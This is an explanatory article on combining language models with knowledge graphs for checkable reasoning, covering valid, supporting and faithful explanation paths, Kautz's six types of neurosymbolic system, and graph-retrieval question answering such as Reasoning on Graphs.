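# Language Models Paired with Knowledge Graphs for Explainable Reasoning, and Kautz's Six Types of Neurosymbolic System

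## Language models, knowledge graphs and what an explanation must do

A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network, which learns patterns from examples, with explicit symbols and operations on them. The computer scientist Henry Kautz has sorted these systems into six types. A common design pairs a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with a knowledge graph, a database that stores individual facts in a fixed form. Researchers build these pairs partly for accuracy, but they also want answers that come with reasons a person can read and check. An engineer deciding whether to change a machine's settings, for example, can do little with a recommendation that gives no reasons.

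### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model produces text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set by training rather than by hand. The weights also store the model's information about subjects such as film directors or baseball, which is called its parametric knowledge. They contain no entry for Steven Spielberg that anyone could look up, correct or trace to a source.

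A language model performs billions of computations for each word it writes, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), and the company's researchers had to build special tools to follow even a few of them. In one experiment they asked Claude for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. They found activity representing that Dallas is in Texas, then separate activity representing that Austin is the capital of Texas. When they replaced the Texas activity with California's, the answer changed to Sacramento. This showed that the model had used Texas as an intermediate step. But the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and a person needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of tens of words.

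Asking the model for its reasons would be much easier, but its answer can be wrong. The same researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95. It described adding the columns and carrying the 1, as children learn to do. That method is correct, but the network didn't use it. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

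### Facts as triples

The facts in a knowledge graph, by contrast, can be read directly. The term took its modern meaning from Google's 2012 announcement of its Knowledge Graph, and people still disagree about the definition. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) defines it broadly as a graph of data meant to accumulate and convey knowledge of the real world, whose nodes represent entities and whose edges represent relations between them. Each edge and the two nodes it joins form a triple, which is one fact in the form (entity, relation, entity). The order matters, since (Lou Seal, mascot of, San Francisco Giants) is true and its reverse makes no sense. Wikidata and Freebase are large public graphs that volunteers helped to write, while companies such as Airbnb and Bloomberg keep private ones.

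A single triple can state that Santiago is the capital of Chile, but "all capitals are cities" is about a whole class of things, and a graph needs an ontology to hold it. An ontology formally defines the classes and relations a graph may use and the rules that hold among them. *Ontological model identification based on data from heterogeneous sources* (2022) calls those rules axioms. A program can combine the triple and the rule to derive that Santiago is a city, even if nobody entered that fact. As Hogan and colleagues point out, maintainers can put off defining a schema when they start a graph, which makes it easy to grow but also means that some graphs have few rules to reason with.

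A hop is a move along one triple. A reasoning path is a chain of triples that leads from an entity named in a question to a proposed answer. A multi-hop question takes several hops to answer.

### A question and six triples

Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, illustrate their method with a question that is small enough to answer by hand: "Which American directors have worked with actors who won the Best Actor Oscar?" Take a toy graph with just six triples:

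- (Best Actor Oscar, winner, Colin Firth)
- (Best Actor Oscar, winner, Daniel Day-Lewis)
- (Colin Firth, worked with, Tom Hooper)
- (Daniel Day-Lewis, worked with, Steven Spielberg)
- (Tom Hooper, nationality, United Kingdom)
- (Steven Spielberg, nationality, United States)

The search starts at Best Actor Oscar, the entity named in the question. Following *winner* leads to Firth and Day-Lewis, and following *worked with* from each of them leads to two candidates, Hooper and Spielberg. The question asks for an American director, so the last step is to follow *nationality* from each candidate. This rules out Hooper, who is linked to the United Kingdom, and leaves Spielberg, who is linked to the United States, as the answer.

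Liu and colleagues write the last step as an intersection of two sets, the candidates and the entities that meet the condition: {Hooper, Spielberg} ∩ {Spielberg} = {Spielberg}. They keep the sets separate because many systems use the graph to find candidates but rely on the language model's memory to check the condition. The model may then wrongly recall Hooper as American and return both names.

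### What a missing triple means

The hand calculation dropped Hooper because the graph lists him as British, but that step relies on an unstated assumption about facts absent from the graph. People can hold two nationalities, and none of the six triples rules out a second one for him.

A triple missing from a knowledge graph counts as false under the closed-world assumption and as unknown under the open-world assumption. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) illustrates the difference with a graph that has no triple linking Leonard Nimoy to *Star Wars*. Under the closed-world assumption, Nimoy was not in the film, while under the open-world assumption he may or may not have been. RDF, the standard format for triples on the web, uses the open-world assumption.

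The closed-world assumption excludes Hooper from the answer to the Oscar question. An open-world program can exclude him only if the ontology says that a person has at most one nationality and that the United Kingdom and the United States are different countries. But many people have more than one nationality. If Spielberg's nationality is missing from the graph, a closed-world program returns an empty list, as though no such director existed, while an open-world program can keep him as a possibility. The closed-world assumption suits a complete list, such as an airline's own timetable, much better than a film graph that volunteers fill in.

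A better search method cannot solve this problem, as Li and Song (2026) prove in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*. Suppose the Oscar graph is missing the triple for Spielberg's nationality. The graph looks the same whether or not he is American, so any rule that consults only the graph must give the same verdict in both cases. Rejecting him loses a true answer if he is American, and accepting him lets in a false answer if he is not. Li and Song conclude that a system should treat a claim the graph contradicts differently from a claim the graph merely lacks, and should be able to abstain or look for more evidence when the claim is merely missing.

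### Valid, supporting and faithful

Suppose a system answers the Oscar question and shows a reasoning path beside the answer. The path is valid if every triple in it is in the graph, which a program can check by looking up the triples. The path is supporting if it is valid and the answer follows from it, with every condition in the question met.

| Path displayed | Answer | Valid? | Supporting? |
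|---|---|---|---|
| Best Actor Oscar → Firth → Hooper | Hooper | Yes | No: Hooper's listed nationality is British |
| Best Actor Oscar → Day-Lewis → Spielberg | Spielberg | Yes | No: nothing in it bears on nationality |
| Best Actor Oscar → Day-Lewis → Spielberg → United States | Spielberg | Yes | Yes |
| Best Actor Oscar → Firth → Spielberg | Spielberg | No: the graph has no triple joining Firth to Spielberg | No |

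The Hooper path is the one to worry about, because its answer is wrong even though every step is correct and it leads from the right starting point to a director. The path from Firth to Spielberg has the opposite defect, since it reaches the right answer by a route that is not in the graph, whether or not the two men have worked together. Li and Song describe the same defect with a harder example, the question of which World Series the team with the mascot Lou Seal last won. The supported route runs from Lou Seal to the San Francisco Giants to 2014. A model can also reach 2014 through the wrong team or by reversing a relation, and checking only the final answer will miss this. Retrieving facts on the right topic does not help much, because a system can fetch relevant baseball facts and still reverse the mascot relation.

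Validity and support are relations between a path, a question and a graph, and do not depend on what happened in the language model. A faithful explanation reports what the system's answer actually depended on, so faithfulness does depend on the model. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes Camburu's definition of faithfulness as the accuracy with which an explanation describes the model's decision-making process. It concludes that an objectively correct explanation can be unfaithful, because the model may have reached the same conclusion another way.

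When a language model's prompt contains the question and all six triples of the Oscar graph, the model answers "Steven Spielberg" and prints a supporting path through Day-Lewis to the United States. But Spielberg is also one of the most famous American directors, so the name may have come from the training data, with the path written afterwards to match. One way to find out is to remove the triple that joins Day-Lewis to Spielberg from the prompt, or change Spielberg's nationality to France, and ask again. If the model still answers "Spielberg", its answer did not depend on the path.

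An explanation can also be faithful when the answer is wrong. If a model keeps Hooper on the list because he is American according to its parametric knowledge, an explanation that reports this is faithful. It is also useful, because a reader can find the mistake by checking the graph.

People are easily misled by unfaithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with its stated reasons. If the judge wrongly believes those were the model's reasons, a plausible explanation may be worse than a less plausible one. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps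 users achieve their goals, and warns that unfaithful explanations can give users unjustified confidence and hide the ways a model fails. A neat chain of triples is a highly plausible kind of explanation, so it calls for care.

How faithful an explanation must be depends on what the user needs it for. A supporting path is enough for checking one answer, because true triples justify the answer however the model found it. But a user deciding whether to trust the system with many more questions needs to know what its answers depend on.

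### The case for pairing the two

The claim to be tested is that a knowledge graph gives a language model facts that people can read, correct and trace to a source, and that the model helps a graph and its query program handle ordinary language and tolerate gaps.

In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, a paper for the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Belle and Marcus (2026) make the general argument for combining neural and symbolic systems. Their complaints about purely neural systems include opacity, the difficulty of adding expert knowledge, and outputs that may break rules the system should obey. They say purely symbolic systems fail because almost no application comes with complete knowledge, few assertions are categorically true, and hand-written logic copes badly with raw data such as images. Knowledge graphs are the first strand they list in a field they call a "broad church".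 They think the combination is probably necessary for progress, but they call it insufficient and deny that it is a magic bullet for trustworthiness.

Part of the paper is already dated, because it relies on studies from 2022 to 2025 in which language models failed at planning and multi-step procedures, and models have since become far better reasoners. Belle and Marcus can reply that they count a language model as neurosymbolic if it calls a code interpreter or has its proofs checked by a theorem prover, and much of the progress came from such systems. They acknowledge in a footnote that it is debatable whether an interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver. This dispute hardly matters for explanation, since a model that reasons very well inside its weights is still hard to inspect. The paper argues that explicit symbols "possibly" aid transparency, but it offers no experiment to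 support this.

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) treats explanation as a two-way channel between system and user. The user needs to be able to inspect what the system does and to give it knowledge in a well-defined form. A graph seems to meet both needs, since a person can read the triple about Hooper's nationality and correct it if it is wrong. But the paper also notes that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems, cannot explain why it proposed a particular intermediate step, even though a proof checker verifies every proof it produces. In the terms above, it has excellent support but no faithful explanation of its choices. A language model with a graph could easily have the same problem.

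A language model's ability to handle ordinary language is a real gain, because a query program that expects the relation *worked with* cannot use "made films with" until someone connects the two. Its tolerance of gaps in the graph is a more doubtful benefit. If Spielberg's nationality is missing, the model can supply it from parametric knowledge and still answer the question. But it relies on the same knowledge when it wrongly calls Hooper an American, and the answer no longer rests on a path that anyone can check.

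A project at Penn State University shows what people hope to get from the combination in practice. Penn State (2026) announced in July that the industrial engineer Soundar Kumara would lead it, with first-phase funding from the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme for AI in science. Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers*, published in November, describes two case studies, weld inspection at a Pennsylvania manufacturer and the rebalancing of an assembly line with General Motors. For the welds, neural models learn to spot defects in images, and a knowledge graph holds welding rules and standards. If the system detects porosity, it can follow the links from that defect to a likely cause, such as an electrode that travelled too fast, and suggest an adjustment for a welder to assess. Engineers can add rules as they learn them.

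The project has so far published plans but no results. The welding example also shows that such an explanation is only partial. The link from porosity to travel speed can be valid even if the voltage caused the fault in this particular weld, which is the Hooper problem again. And the graph can't explain why the neural model classified a patch of the image as porosity.

Most of the evidence on language models and graphs comes from question answering, and two sets of test questions recur, both written for Freebase and both containing some errors. WebQSP has 1,639 test questions, most of which need one or two hops and carry no extra condition. ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) has 3,520, of which 2,266 carry an extra condition. Hits@1 is the share of questions a system gets right, judged by its top answer or, as Liu and colleagues count it, by whether any of its answers is correct. F1 balances precision,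 the share of returned answers that are correct, against recall, the share of correct answers that are returned. Replying "Hooper and Spielberg" to the Oscar question gives a precision of one half, full recall and an F1 of two thirds. Neither Hits@1 nor F1 takes the path into account. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, reached an F1 of 47.7 out of 100 on WebQSP without access to a graph.

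## Kautz's six types of neurosymbolic system

Belle and Marcus's "broad church" includes systems that have little in common beyond containing a neural network and some symbols. Henry Kautz's list of six types is a widely used way to tell them apart. Kautz, then a professor at the University of Rochester, first presented the list in a lecture at the AAAI conference in New York on 10 February 2020. The lecture was mostly about other topics, and its abstract, which ROC HCI's *The Third AI Summer* reproduces, doesn't mention neurosymbolic systems. Kautz introduced the types near the end, with only an example or two for each. He wrote the lecture up for *AI Magazine* in 2022, and that article is the main source for the definitions.

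### How to read the names

Each name combines *Neuro*, for a neural network, and *Symbolic*, for explicit symbols or a program that works on them. The punctuation shows how the two relate.

Square brackets mark a subroutine, a procedure that a main program calls when it needs a result. The word outside the brackets is the caller, so Symbolic[Neuro] is a symbolic program that calls a neural network, and Neuro[Symbolic] is a neural network that calls a symbolic program. A vertical bar, as in Neuro | Symbolic, marks coroutines, two parts that do their own jobs and pass results to each other, with neither in charge. The arrow in Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro means that symbolic rules become training data for a network. The subscript in Neuro_{Symbolic} means that symbolic rules shape the network's structure. Symbolic Neuro symbolic reads from left to right, so symbols go in, a network processes them,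 and symbols come out.

### Symbolic Neuro symbolic and Symbolic[Neuro]

Type 1, Symbolic Neuro symbolic, uses symbols only for its input and output. A language model, for example, converts each word of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through the network and turns the result back into a word. In his slides *The Third AI Summer*, Kautz (2021) calls this the standard operating procedure of deep learning.

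Ordinary deep learning is an odd entry on a list of neurosymbolic systems, but it is a useful baseline because it has only vectors between the input words and the output words. Lamb, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Neural Networks Meet Neural-Symbolic Computing*, accept that some people will think its inclusion a stretch. Kokel (2020), who attended Kautz's lecture and summarized it in *The 6 Types of Neuro-Symbolic Systems*, would not count it as neurosymbolic.

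In Type 2, Symbolic[Neuro], a symbolic program calls a neural network as a subroutine. Kautz's example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo chooses a move by Monte Carlo tree search. The search program follows a promising line of moves and replies until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. It then calls a neural network to estimate how good the position is and which moves from it are worth trying. The search program uses the estimate to update its ratings of all the positions along that line, then starts again from the current position in the game. After many rounds, it plays the move it has explored most.

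In AlphaGo, the rules of Go and the search bookkeeping are symbolic, and only the judgement of positions is neural. A person can therefore look up which lines of play AlphaGo considered and how it rated them. But each rating rests on numbers that the network produces without explanation.

### Neuro | Symbolic

In type 3, a neural network turns raw input such as an image into symbols, and a symbolic reasoner works on them. Kautz's example is the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner (Mao, Gan, Kohli, Tenenbaum and Wu, 2019), which answers questions about pictures.

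One part of the system finds the objects in the picture and computes a vector for each. Another translates the question into a short program in a small, specialized language. For "How many cubes are behind the red ball?", the program would pick out the red ball, find the objects behind it, keep the cubes and count them. A reasoner then runs the program on the objects. Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues (2022) report in *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* that nobody has to label the objects or write out the programs for training. With a tenth of the training images, the system did about as well as rival systems trained on all of them. However, the pictures were synthetic, and people had to design the programs' language by hand.

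The Concept Learner differs from AlphaGo in how its parts depend on each other. AlphaGo's search can call its network to assess a position at any point and then continue. In the Concept Learner, the network handles perception and the reasoner answers questions, and the reasoner's mistakes help train the network. Kokel's preferred example, a system by Illanes and colleagues, shows this two-way dependence more clearly. In it, a symbolic planner and a neural agent that learns by trial and error each use the other's output.

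A reader can follow the Concept Learner's program line by line, which isn't possible with AlphaGo's ratings. The system is weaker at the step before the program runs, when the neural network identifies the objects. If the network mistakes a ball for a cube, even a correct program returns the wrong count, and nothing in the program reveals the mistake.

### Two ways to put rules into a network

The next two types contain no separate symbolic program once training is over. The rules go into the network beforehand.

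Type 4, Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro, puts symbolic rules into a neural network through its training data. A rule "from A, get B" becomes a training pair, with A as the input and B as the correct output. Kautz's example is *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (2020), in which Lample and Charton trained a network to integrate functions. The rule that the integral of xⁿ is xⁿ⁺¹/(n+1) gives pairs such as x² and x³/3. The network reads a formula as a sequence of symbols and writes another formula, much as a translation system turns French into English.

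The network is trained on many consequences of the rules but stores none of the rules in a form anyone could look up. Kautz notes on the slide that it has no guarantee of correctness. That matters little here, since a standard algebra program can differentiate the answer and check whether the result matches the original function. Like AlphaProof's proof checker, this check shows only that an answer is right.

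Type 5, Neuro_{Symbolic}, uses rules as templates for structures inside the network. Kautz gives two examples, and both need a little mathematics.

Tensor product representations, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky devised, store a structure as a sum of products of vectors. Take the triple (Daniel Day-Lewis, worked with, Steven Spielberg). Let **d** and **s** be vectors for the two men, and let **r₁** and **r₂** be vectors for the first and second place in the relation, each of length one and at right angles to each other. The pair is then stored as the matrix

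T = **d r₁**ᵀ + **s r₂**ᵀ

To find out who stands in second place, multiply by **r₂**:

T**r₂** = **d**(**r₁** · **r₂**) + **s**(**r₂** · **r₂**) = **d** × 0 + **s** × 1 = **s**

The network holds nothing but numbers, yet the template lets it put a structure together and take it apart again.

Logic tensor networks, by Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2016), build a small network in the shape of each logical rule. Every statement gets a degree of truth between 0 and 1. The truth of "if P then A" is the larger of 1 minus the truth of P and the truth of A. Kautz's slides reproduce an example with fourteen people. The data show who smokes for all fourteen, but who has cancer only for the first eight. The example also includes general rules, such as that smoking causes cancer and that friends of smokers tend to smoke. Suppose the network gives "this person smokes" a truth of 0.9 and "this person has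 cancer" a truth of 0.2. The rule that smoking causes cancer then scores max(0.1, 0.2) = 0.2 for that person, and training adjusts the network to raise this low score. Through this training, the network produces an estimate for each of the six people whose cancer status is unknown.

The degrees of truth are necessary because the facts and rules would contradict each other if all of them had to be strictly true. Training therefore pushes the network to satisfy the rules, but the data can override them. The trained network can then compute a number for how true any statement is. Kautz credits these methods with encoding part-whole relations and hierarchies of concepts, but leaves open whether they can do what he calls combinatorial reasoning by cases. A Sudoku solver reasons this way when it supposes that a square holds a 3, reaches a contradiction, and goes back to try a 7.

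### Neuro[Symbolic]

Type 6 is Kautz's answer to that problem and, he says, his favourite. He proposes embedding a real symbolic reasoning engine in a neural network. The network would handle perception and everyday judgement, and call the engine when a problem needs exact search. His interest in search goes back at least to 1992, when he and Bart Selman showed how to solve planning problems by turning them into logical formulas and searching for values that make the formulas true.

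This division of labour is based on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), which describes human thought as the work of two systems. System 1 is fast, automatic and effortless, and recognises a face or finishes a familiar phrase. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and does things like long multiplication. Kautz compares the neural network to System 1 and the symbolic engine to System 2. He adds that deliberate reasoning is rare in ordinary animal life but common in business.

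The comparison is loose. Kahneman spoke at the same conference as Kautz, and d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, quote him as agreeing that System 2 involves some manipulation of symbols. But he also said that System 1 "certainly knows language", which fits badly with assigning language to the symbolic side. Hamilton and colleagues report that Kahneman later said the idea of two systems "may have been adopted more than it should have been". The comparison remains popular. Szeider (2026), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, a tutorial on joining language models to solvers, casts the model as System 1 and the solver as System 2.

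In Kautz's design, the network passes problems to the engine through what he calls the attention schema, an internal model of what the system is currently attending to. This differs from the network's attention, which is the weight it gives to different parts of its input. Kautz proposes that when attention to a concept becomes very high, the system decodes the concept from a vector into a symbol and enters it in the schema. If an entry is a goal, the system starts deliberate reasoning, and the engine searches over only the symbols in the schema.

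A maze makes the sequence concrete. The system is in a maze and wants to reach a piece of cheese.

1. The network perceives the maze and recognises that getting to the cheese is a route-finding task.
2. A decoder writes the goal in symbols, as Go_To(Cheese).
3. The symbolic engine runs an algorithm that finds the shortest path.
4. The engine returns a plan that begins: forward one, turn left, forward three.
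5. An encoder turns the plan back into vectors, which the network can act on.

If anyone built such a system, it would leave an unusually good record of its reasoning. A person could read the goal, the symbols the engine worked with and the plan, and could check that the path is the shortest. The record would not show why the network chose the cheese as its goal. If the network had misread the maze, the engine would find the best route through the misread version, which might not work in the real maze.

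### The objections, and Kautz's replies

An alternative is to leave the schema in vectors and let a neural network do the reasoning as well. Yoshua Bengio, Bernhard Schölkopf and others had proposed networks along these lines. Kautz replies that symbols give access to very efficient search algorithms, and points to a 2016 computer proof by Marijn Heule and colleagues. The proof, which takes up 200 terabytes, shows that however one colours the whole numbers red or blue, some three numbers of the same colour will satisfy a² + b² = c². This is a good argument for calling a solver on problems of that kind, but a weak one for a short chain of facts, which a network may well get right without help.

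A second objection is that a network can't be trained by backpropagation through a symbolic engine. Backpropagation works out how a small change in each weight would change the error, passing this information backwards through every step of the calculation. A symbolic engine takes discrete steps, so the information cannot pass through it. Kautz accepts this, but says that nobody would want to backpropagate through a trillion inference steps. The network can instead learn from the engine's inputs and outputs alone. This reply has held up well. When developers use reinforcement learning to teach a language model to run code, they reward good results and don't need to backpropagate through the code interpreter.

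The last objection is that the engine handles only logic, while much human reasoning is not logical in form. Kautz thinks the design could extend to probabilities but probably not to reasoning by similarity, such as judging that a new case resembles an old one. This is a large concession, since earlier in the same slides he calls reasoning about similarity vital in most real-world domains. He replies that the engine is meant for expert reasoning rather than common sense, which makes it "a step toward superintelligence, not human intelligence". The network around the engine can still judge similarity, but the design has no way to combine such judgments with logic in a single chain of reasoning, as a doctor does when weighing a strict dosage rule against a resemblance to last year's patient.

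Early surveys found no finished example of Neuro[Symbolic], and d'Avila Garcez and Lamb wrote in December 2020 that none existed. Kautz has since turned to a closely related approach. The University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, the web page for his current research, describes the aim as enabling large language models to use formal reasoning tools. A language model that decides by itself to call a solver fits the bracket notation, in which a neural system calls a symbolic one, although it has no attention schema.

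### From the lecture to the article

Kautz's list changed between 2020 and 2022, and papers that cite different versions can seem to contradict each other. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, by Saker, Zhou and colleagues, lists five categories based on the video of his lecture, while the 2021 slides have six.

| Type in the 2022 article | Lecture, as Saker and colleagues report it | Slides, 2021 |
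|---|---|---|
| 1 | symbolic Neuro symbolic | symbolic Neuro symbolic |
| 2 | Symbolic[Neuro] | Symbolic[Neuro] |
| 3 | Neuro → Symbolic | Neuro ; Symbolic |
| 4 | Neuro ∪ compile(Symbolic) | Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro |
| 5 | no separate category | Neuro_{Symbolic} |
| 6 | Neuro[Symbolic] | Neuro[Symbolic] |

The lecture had a single heading for systems that compile rules into a network. Hamilton and colleagues report that Kautz later split this heading into types 4 and 5 in his slides, and Kokel also remembers type 5 as a later addition. But Lamb and colleagues say that the lecture outlined six types. Their names for the types match those in the later slides, so they probably worked from the slides.

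The arrow also changed its meaning. In the lecture it stood for a network that feeds a symbolic reasoner, as in the Concept Learner. In the slides it stands for rules being turned into training data, and the Concept Learner is written with a semicolon, which in many programming languages means "do this, then that". The article replaced the semicolon with the bar, which suits the Concept Learner better because a semicolon suggests that the network finishes its work and gets no feedback.

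For two years researchers had only the talk and the slides to go on, and they interpreted the types differently, especially types 4 and 5. In Kautz's type 4, rules become training pairs, while in type 5 they become templates for the network's structure. Hamilton and colleagues, writing shortly before the article came out, separate the two types by whether the knowledge goes into the network's weights or into its loss function, the formula that measures error during training. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb add to type 4 networks whose initial design and weights encode rules. Kokel defines type 4 as rules compiled into the network's structure, which is close to Kautz's definition of type 5, and then can't see why Lample and Charton's network belongs in type 4. The network doesn't fit Kokel's definition, but it fits Kautz's exactly because the rules are in the training pairs.

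### What the types classify

Kautz's six types classify neurosymbolic systems by which part, neural or symbolic, calls or shapes the other. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (2024) says the scheme shows how the symbolic part cooperates with the rest of the system. Saker and colleagues compared the scheme with a 2005 classification that used eight dimensions, including the kind of logic a system uses and whether it mainly learns or mainly reasons. They found that Kautz's categories cover only how the parts interrelate.

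Kautz calls the list one possible taxonomy, but later papers often treat it as an order of increasing integration. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb move from "loosely-coupled" systems such as AlphaGo, through "tightly-coupled" ones in types 4 and 5, to a fully integrated type 6. Hamilton and colleagues likewise call type 6 the most tightly integrated. Kautz's talk gives this reading some support, since he put his favourite type last and ended his slides by naming tighter integration of symbols and networks as the next step for AI.

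The definitions don't support ranking the types by degree of integration, though. Kokel describes Neuro[Symbolic], type 6, as the transpose of Symbolic[Neuro]. The network calls the symbolic engine in the first, and the symbolic program calls the network in the second. In Kautz's maze example, the engine remains a separate program that the network reaches through a decoder and an encoder. As Kautz draws it, type 6 is therefore less integrated than type 5, where the rules are part of the network and there is no separate engine. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb, however, seem to mean a network that carries out the symbolic reasoning itself.

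Kautz's type numbers also don't rank systems by how well they explain themselves. Lample and Charton's type 4 network outputs an answer with no steps, while the Concept Learner, in type 3, produces a program that anyone can follow. In the one survey that counted benefits by type, Hamilton and colleagues scored 59 studies of language processing on five hoped-for benefits, including interpretability, meaning that people can understand what the system does. Type 2 studies achieved 45% of the possible benefits, type 3 achieved 40%, types 4 and 5 together 29.5%, and type 1 21.6%. No study fell into type 6. Two of the four type 2 studies reported interpretability, as did four of the nine in type 3 and six of the 23 in type 1. These counts are small and depend on what each study reported about itself, so they cannot show that type 2 is the best design. But they don't support the idea that systems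 in higher-numbered types give answers that are easier to understand.

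## Supplying graph facts through the prompt or through training

A program can look up a graph's facts when a question arrives and put them in the language model's prompt, or developers can train the model on them beforehand. The choice matters for explanation because people can save a prompt and read the facts in it later, but they can't read them directly from a model's weights.

### From a question to a prompt

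The prompt route is called graph retrieval, and it has four steps.

1. Find the question's entities in the graph. The Oscar question mentions "the Best Actor Oscar", which a real graph might list as "Academy Award for Best Actor", so a program has to match the two names.
2. Select a small part of the graph around those entities. The portion of Freebase that researchers use for WebQSP and CWQ has about 8.3 million triples, far too many for a prompt.
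3. Write the selected triples or paths as lines of text.
4. Put the text and the question in a prompt and let the model answer.

The steps are the same whether people wrote the graph or a language model extracted it from documents. Most research concerns the selection step. Test sets usually supply the matched entities, so published scores leave out the matching errors that a working system would make.

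Even a small language model rarely fails when the prompt contains the right facts and no others. In *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*, Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus (2025) built a test set that can show how much depends on selecting those facts. They had a language model write questions from pieces of Wikidata and recorded exactly which triples each question needs. They then gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each question with only its own triples. It answered correctly twice in a row on all but eight of 1,630 questions, although 47 of the 1,630 first had to be returned to their original wording.

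Real retrievers do much worse. Cattaneo and his co-authors compared several, always with GPT-5-mini writing the final answer. GPT-5-mini got 31% of the questions right without a graph, 67% with Reasoning on Graphs, which fetches whole paths, and 78% with SubgraphRAG, which scores every triple in the neighbourhood and keeps the best 200. SubgraphRAG found 79% of the needed triples, compared with 55% for Reasoning on Graphs, but only two or three of SubgraphRAG's 200 triples were relevant.

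Fetching too many triples is better for accuracy than fetching too few, at least with a capable model, but it makes for worse explanations. A reader who receives 200 triples, of which two or three matter, knows what the model was given but has very little idea why it answered as it did.

### Reasoning on Graphs

A path is much easier to read than an unordered set of triples. *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023) builds its method around paths, and many later systems copy its structure or are compared with it. The system first asks the language model for a plan, which is a relation path z, a sequence of relations without entities, such as *winner → worked with*. A search program then finds every path in the graph that fits the plan, and the model uses those paths to answer the question.

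Luo and colleagues write this as

P(a | q, G) = Σ_z P(a | q, z, G) · P(z | q)

Here q is the question, G is the graph and a is an answer. P(z | q) is the probability that the model writes plan z for this question. P(a | q, z, G) is the probability that it gives answer a after reading the paths retrieved from G using z. Summing the product of these two probabilities over all plans gives the overall probability of the answer.

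Take the six-triple Oscar graph and suppose the model considers two plans. It gives plan A, *winner → worked with*, a probability of 0.6, and plan B, *winner → worked with → nationality*, a probability of 0.4. For plan A, the search starts at Best Actor Oscar and follows only *winner*, which leads to Firth and Day-Lewis. From them it follows only *worked with*, and it stops when the plan runs out:

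- Best Actor Oscar → Colin Firth → Tom Hooper
- Best Actor Oscar → Daniel Day-Lewis → Steven Spielberg

Plan B makes each path one step longer, so the first ends at the United Kingdom and the second at the United States. With plan A's paths, the model must remember which director is American. Suppose it picks Spielberg with a probability of 0.7. With plan B's paths, it can read the nationalities, and the probability rises to 0.95. The total probability for Spielberg is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.80.

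The implemented system simplifies this by keeping only the three most probable plans, running them all, putting every path they find into one prompt and answering once.

Afterwards, a reader can inspect the plans, the paths and the answer. Every path is valid because the search copies its triples from the graph, but a valid path may not support the answer. If the system had run only plan A, the reader would see a path to Hooper and a path to Spielberg, with nothing to show why only one of the two directors is in the answer.

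This sorting of candidates is a large part of what the model contributes. When Luo and colleagues removed the answering step and returned every entity at the end of a path, only 19% of the answers on CWQ were correct. With the model choosing among them, precision rose to 58% on CWQ and from 47% to 75% on WebQSP. The model makes this choice inside the network, so the step that does most to remove wrong answers leaves no record.

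One of the paper's own examples makes the gap visible. The question asks for the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series. The search found two paths through the St. Louis Cardinals, one ending at Busch Stadium and the other at Roger Dean Stadium. The relations are identical in both, so nothing in the paths favours either stadium. The model answered Busch Stadium, which the answer key accepts, and displayed that path as its reason. Whatever tipped the choice, it was something other than the path. (ChatGPT, working without the graph, named Sportsman's Park, where the Cardinals really did play in 1946. Luo and colleagues class this as a hallucination.)

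In another example, the question is what type of government the country with the Northern District has. ChatGPT replied that the name alone doesn't identify a country. Reasoning on Graphs followed a path from Northern District to Israel to "Parliamentary system". The path is clear and checkable, but the test data had already matched "Northern District" to the one in Israel, so the graph wasn't used to resolve the ambiguity ChatGPT pointed out.

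The written explanations that accompany these paths also call for caution. Luo and colleagues gave ChatGPT 2,000 questions with their paths and answers, had it write explanations, and trained their model on the results. The model therefore learned what an explanation looks like from another model's prose, much as Claude seems to have learned from people how to describe column addition. The retrieved paths are a better record than the explanations because a search program produced them.

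The system used LLaMA2-Chat-7B, a small and now very old open model from Meta, and reached an F1 of 70.8 on WebQSP and 56.2 on CWQ. Without the plans and paths, F1 fell to 49.7 and 33.8. With randomly chosen paths, F1 was 35.2 on WebQSP, worse than with no paths, and 37.6 on CWQ, slightly better than with none.

### Teaching a model which path is right

The model has to learn which relations the graph contains before it can write usable plans, so Luo and colleagues trained it on examples. Because nobody had labelled the correct path for each question, they used the shortest paths between the question's entities and the known answer, as did many later systems.

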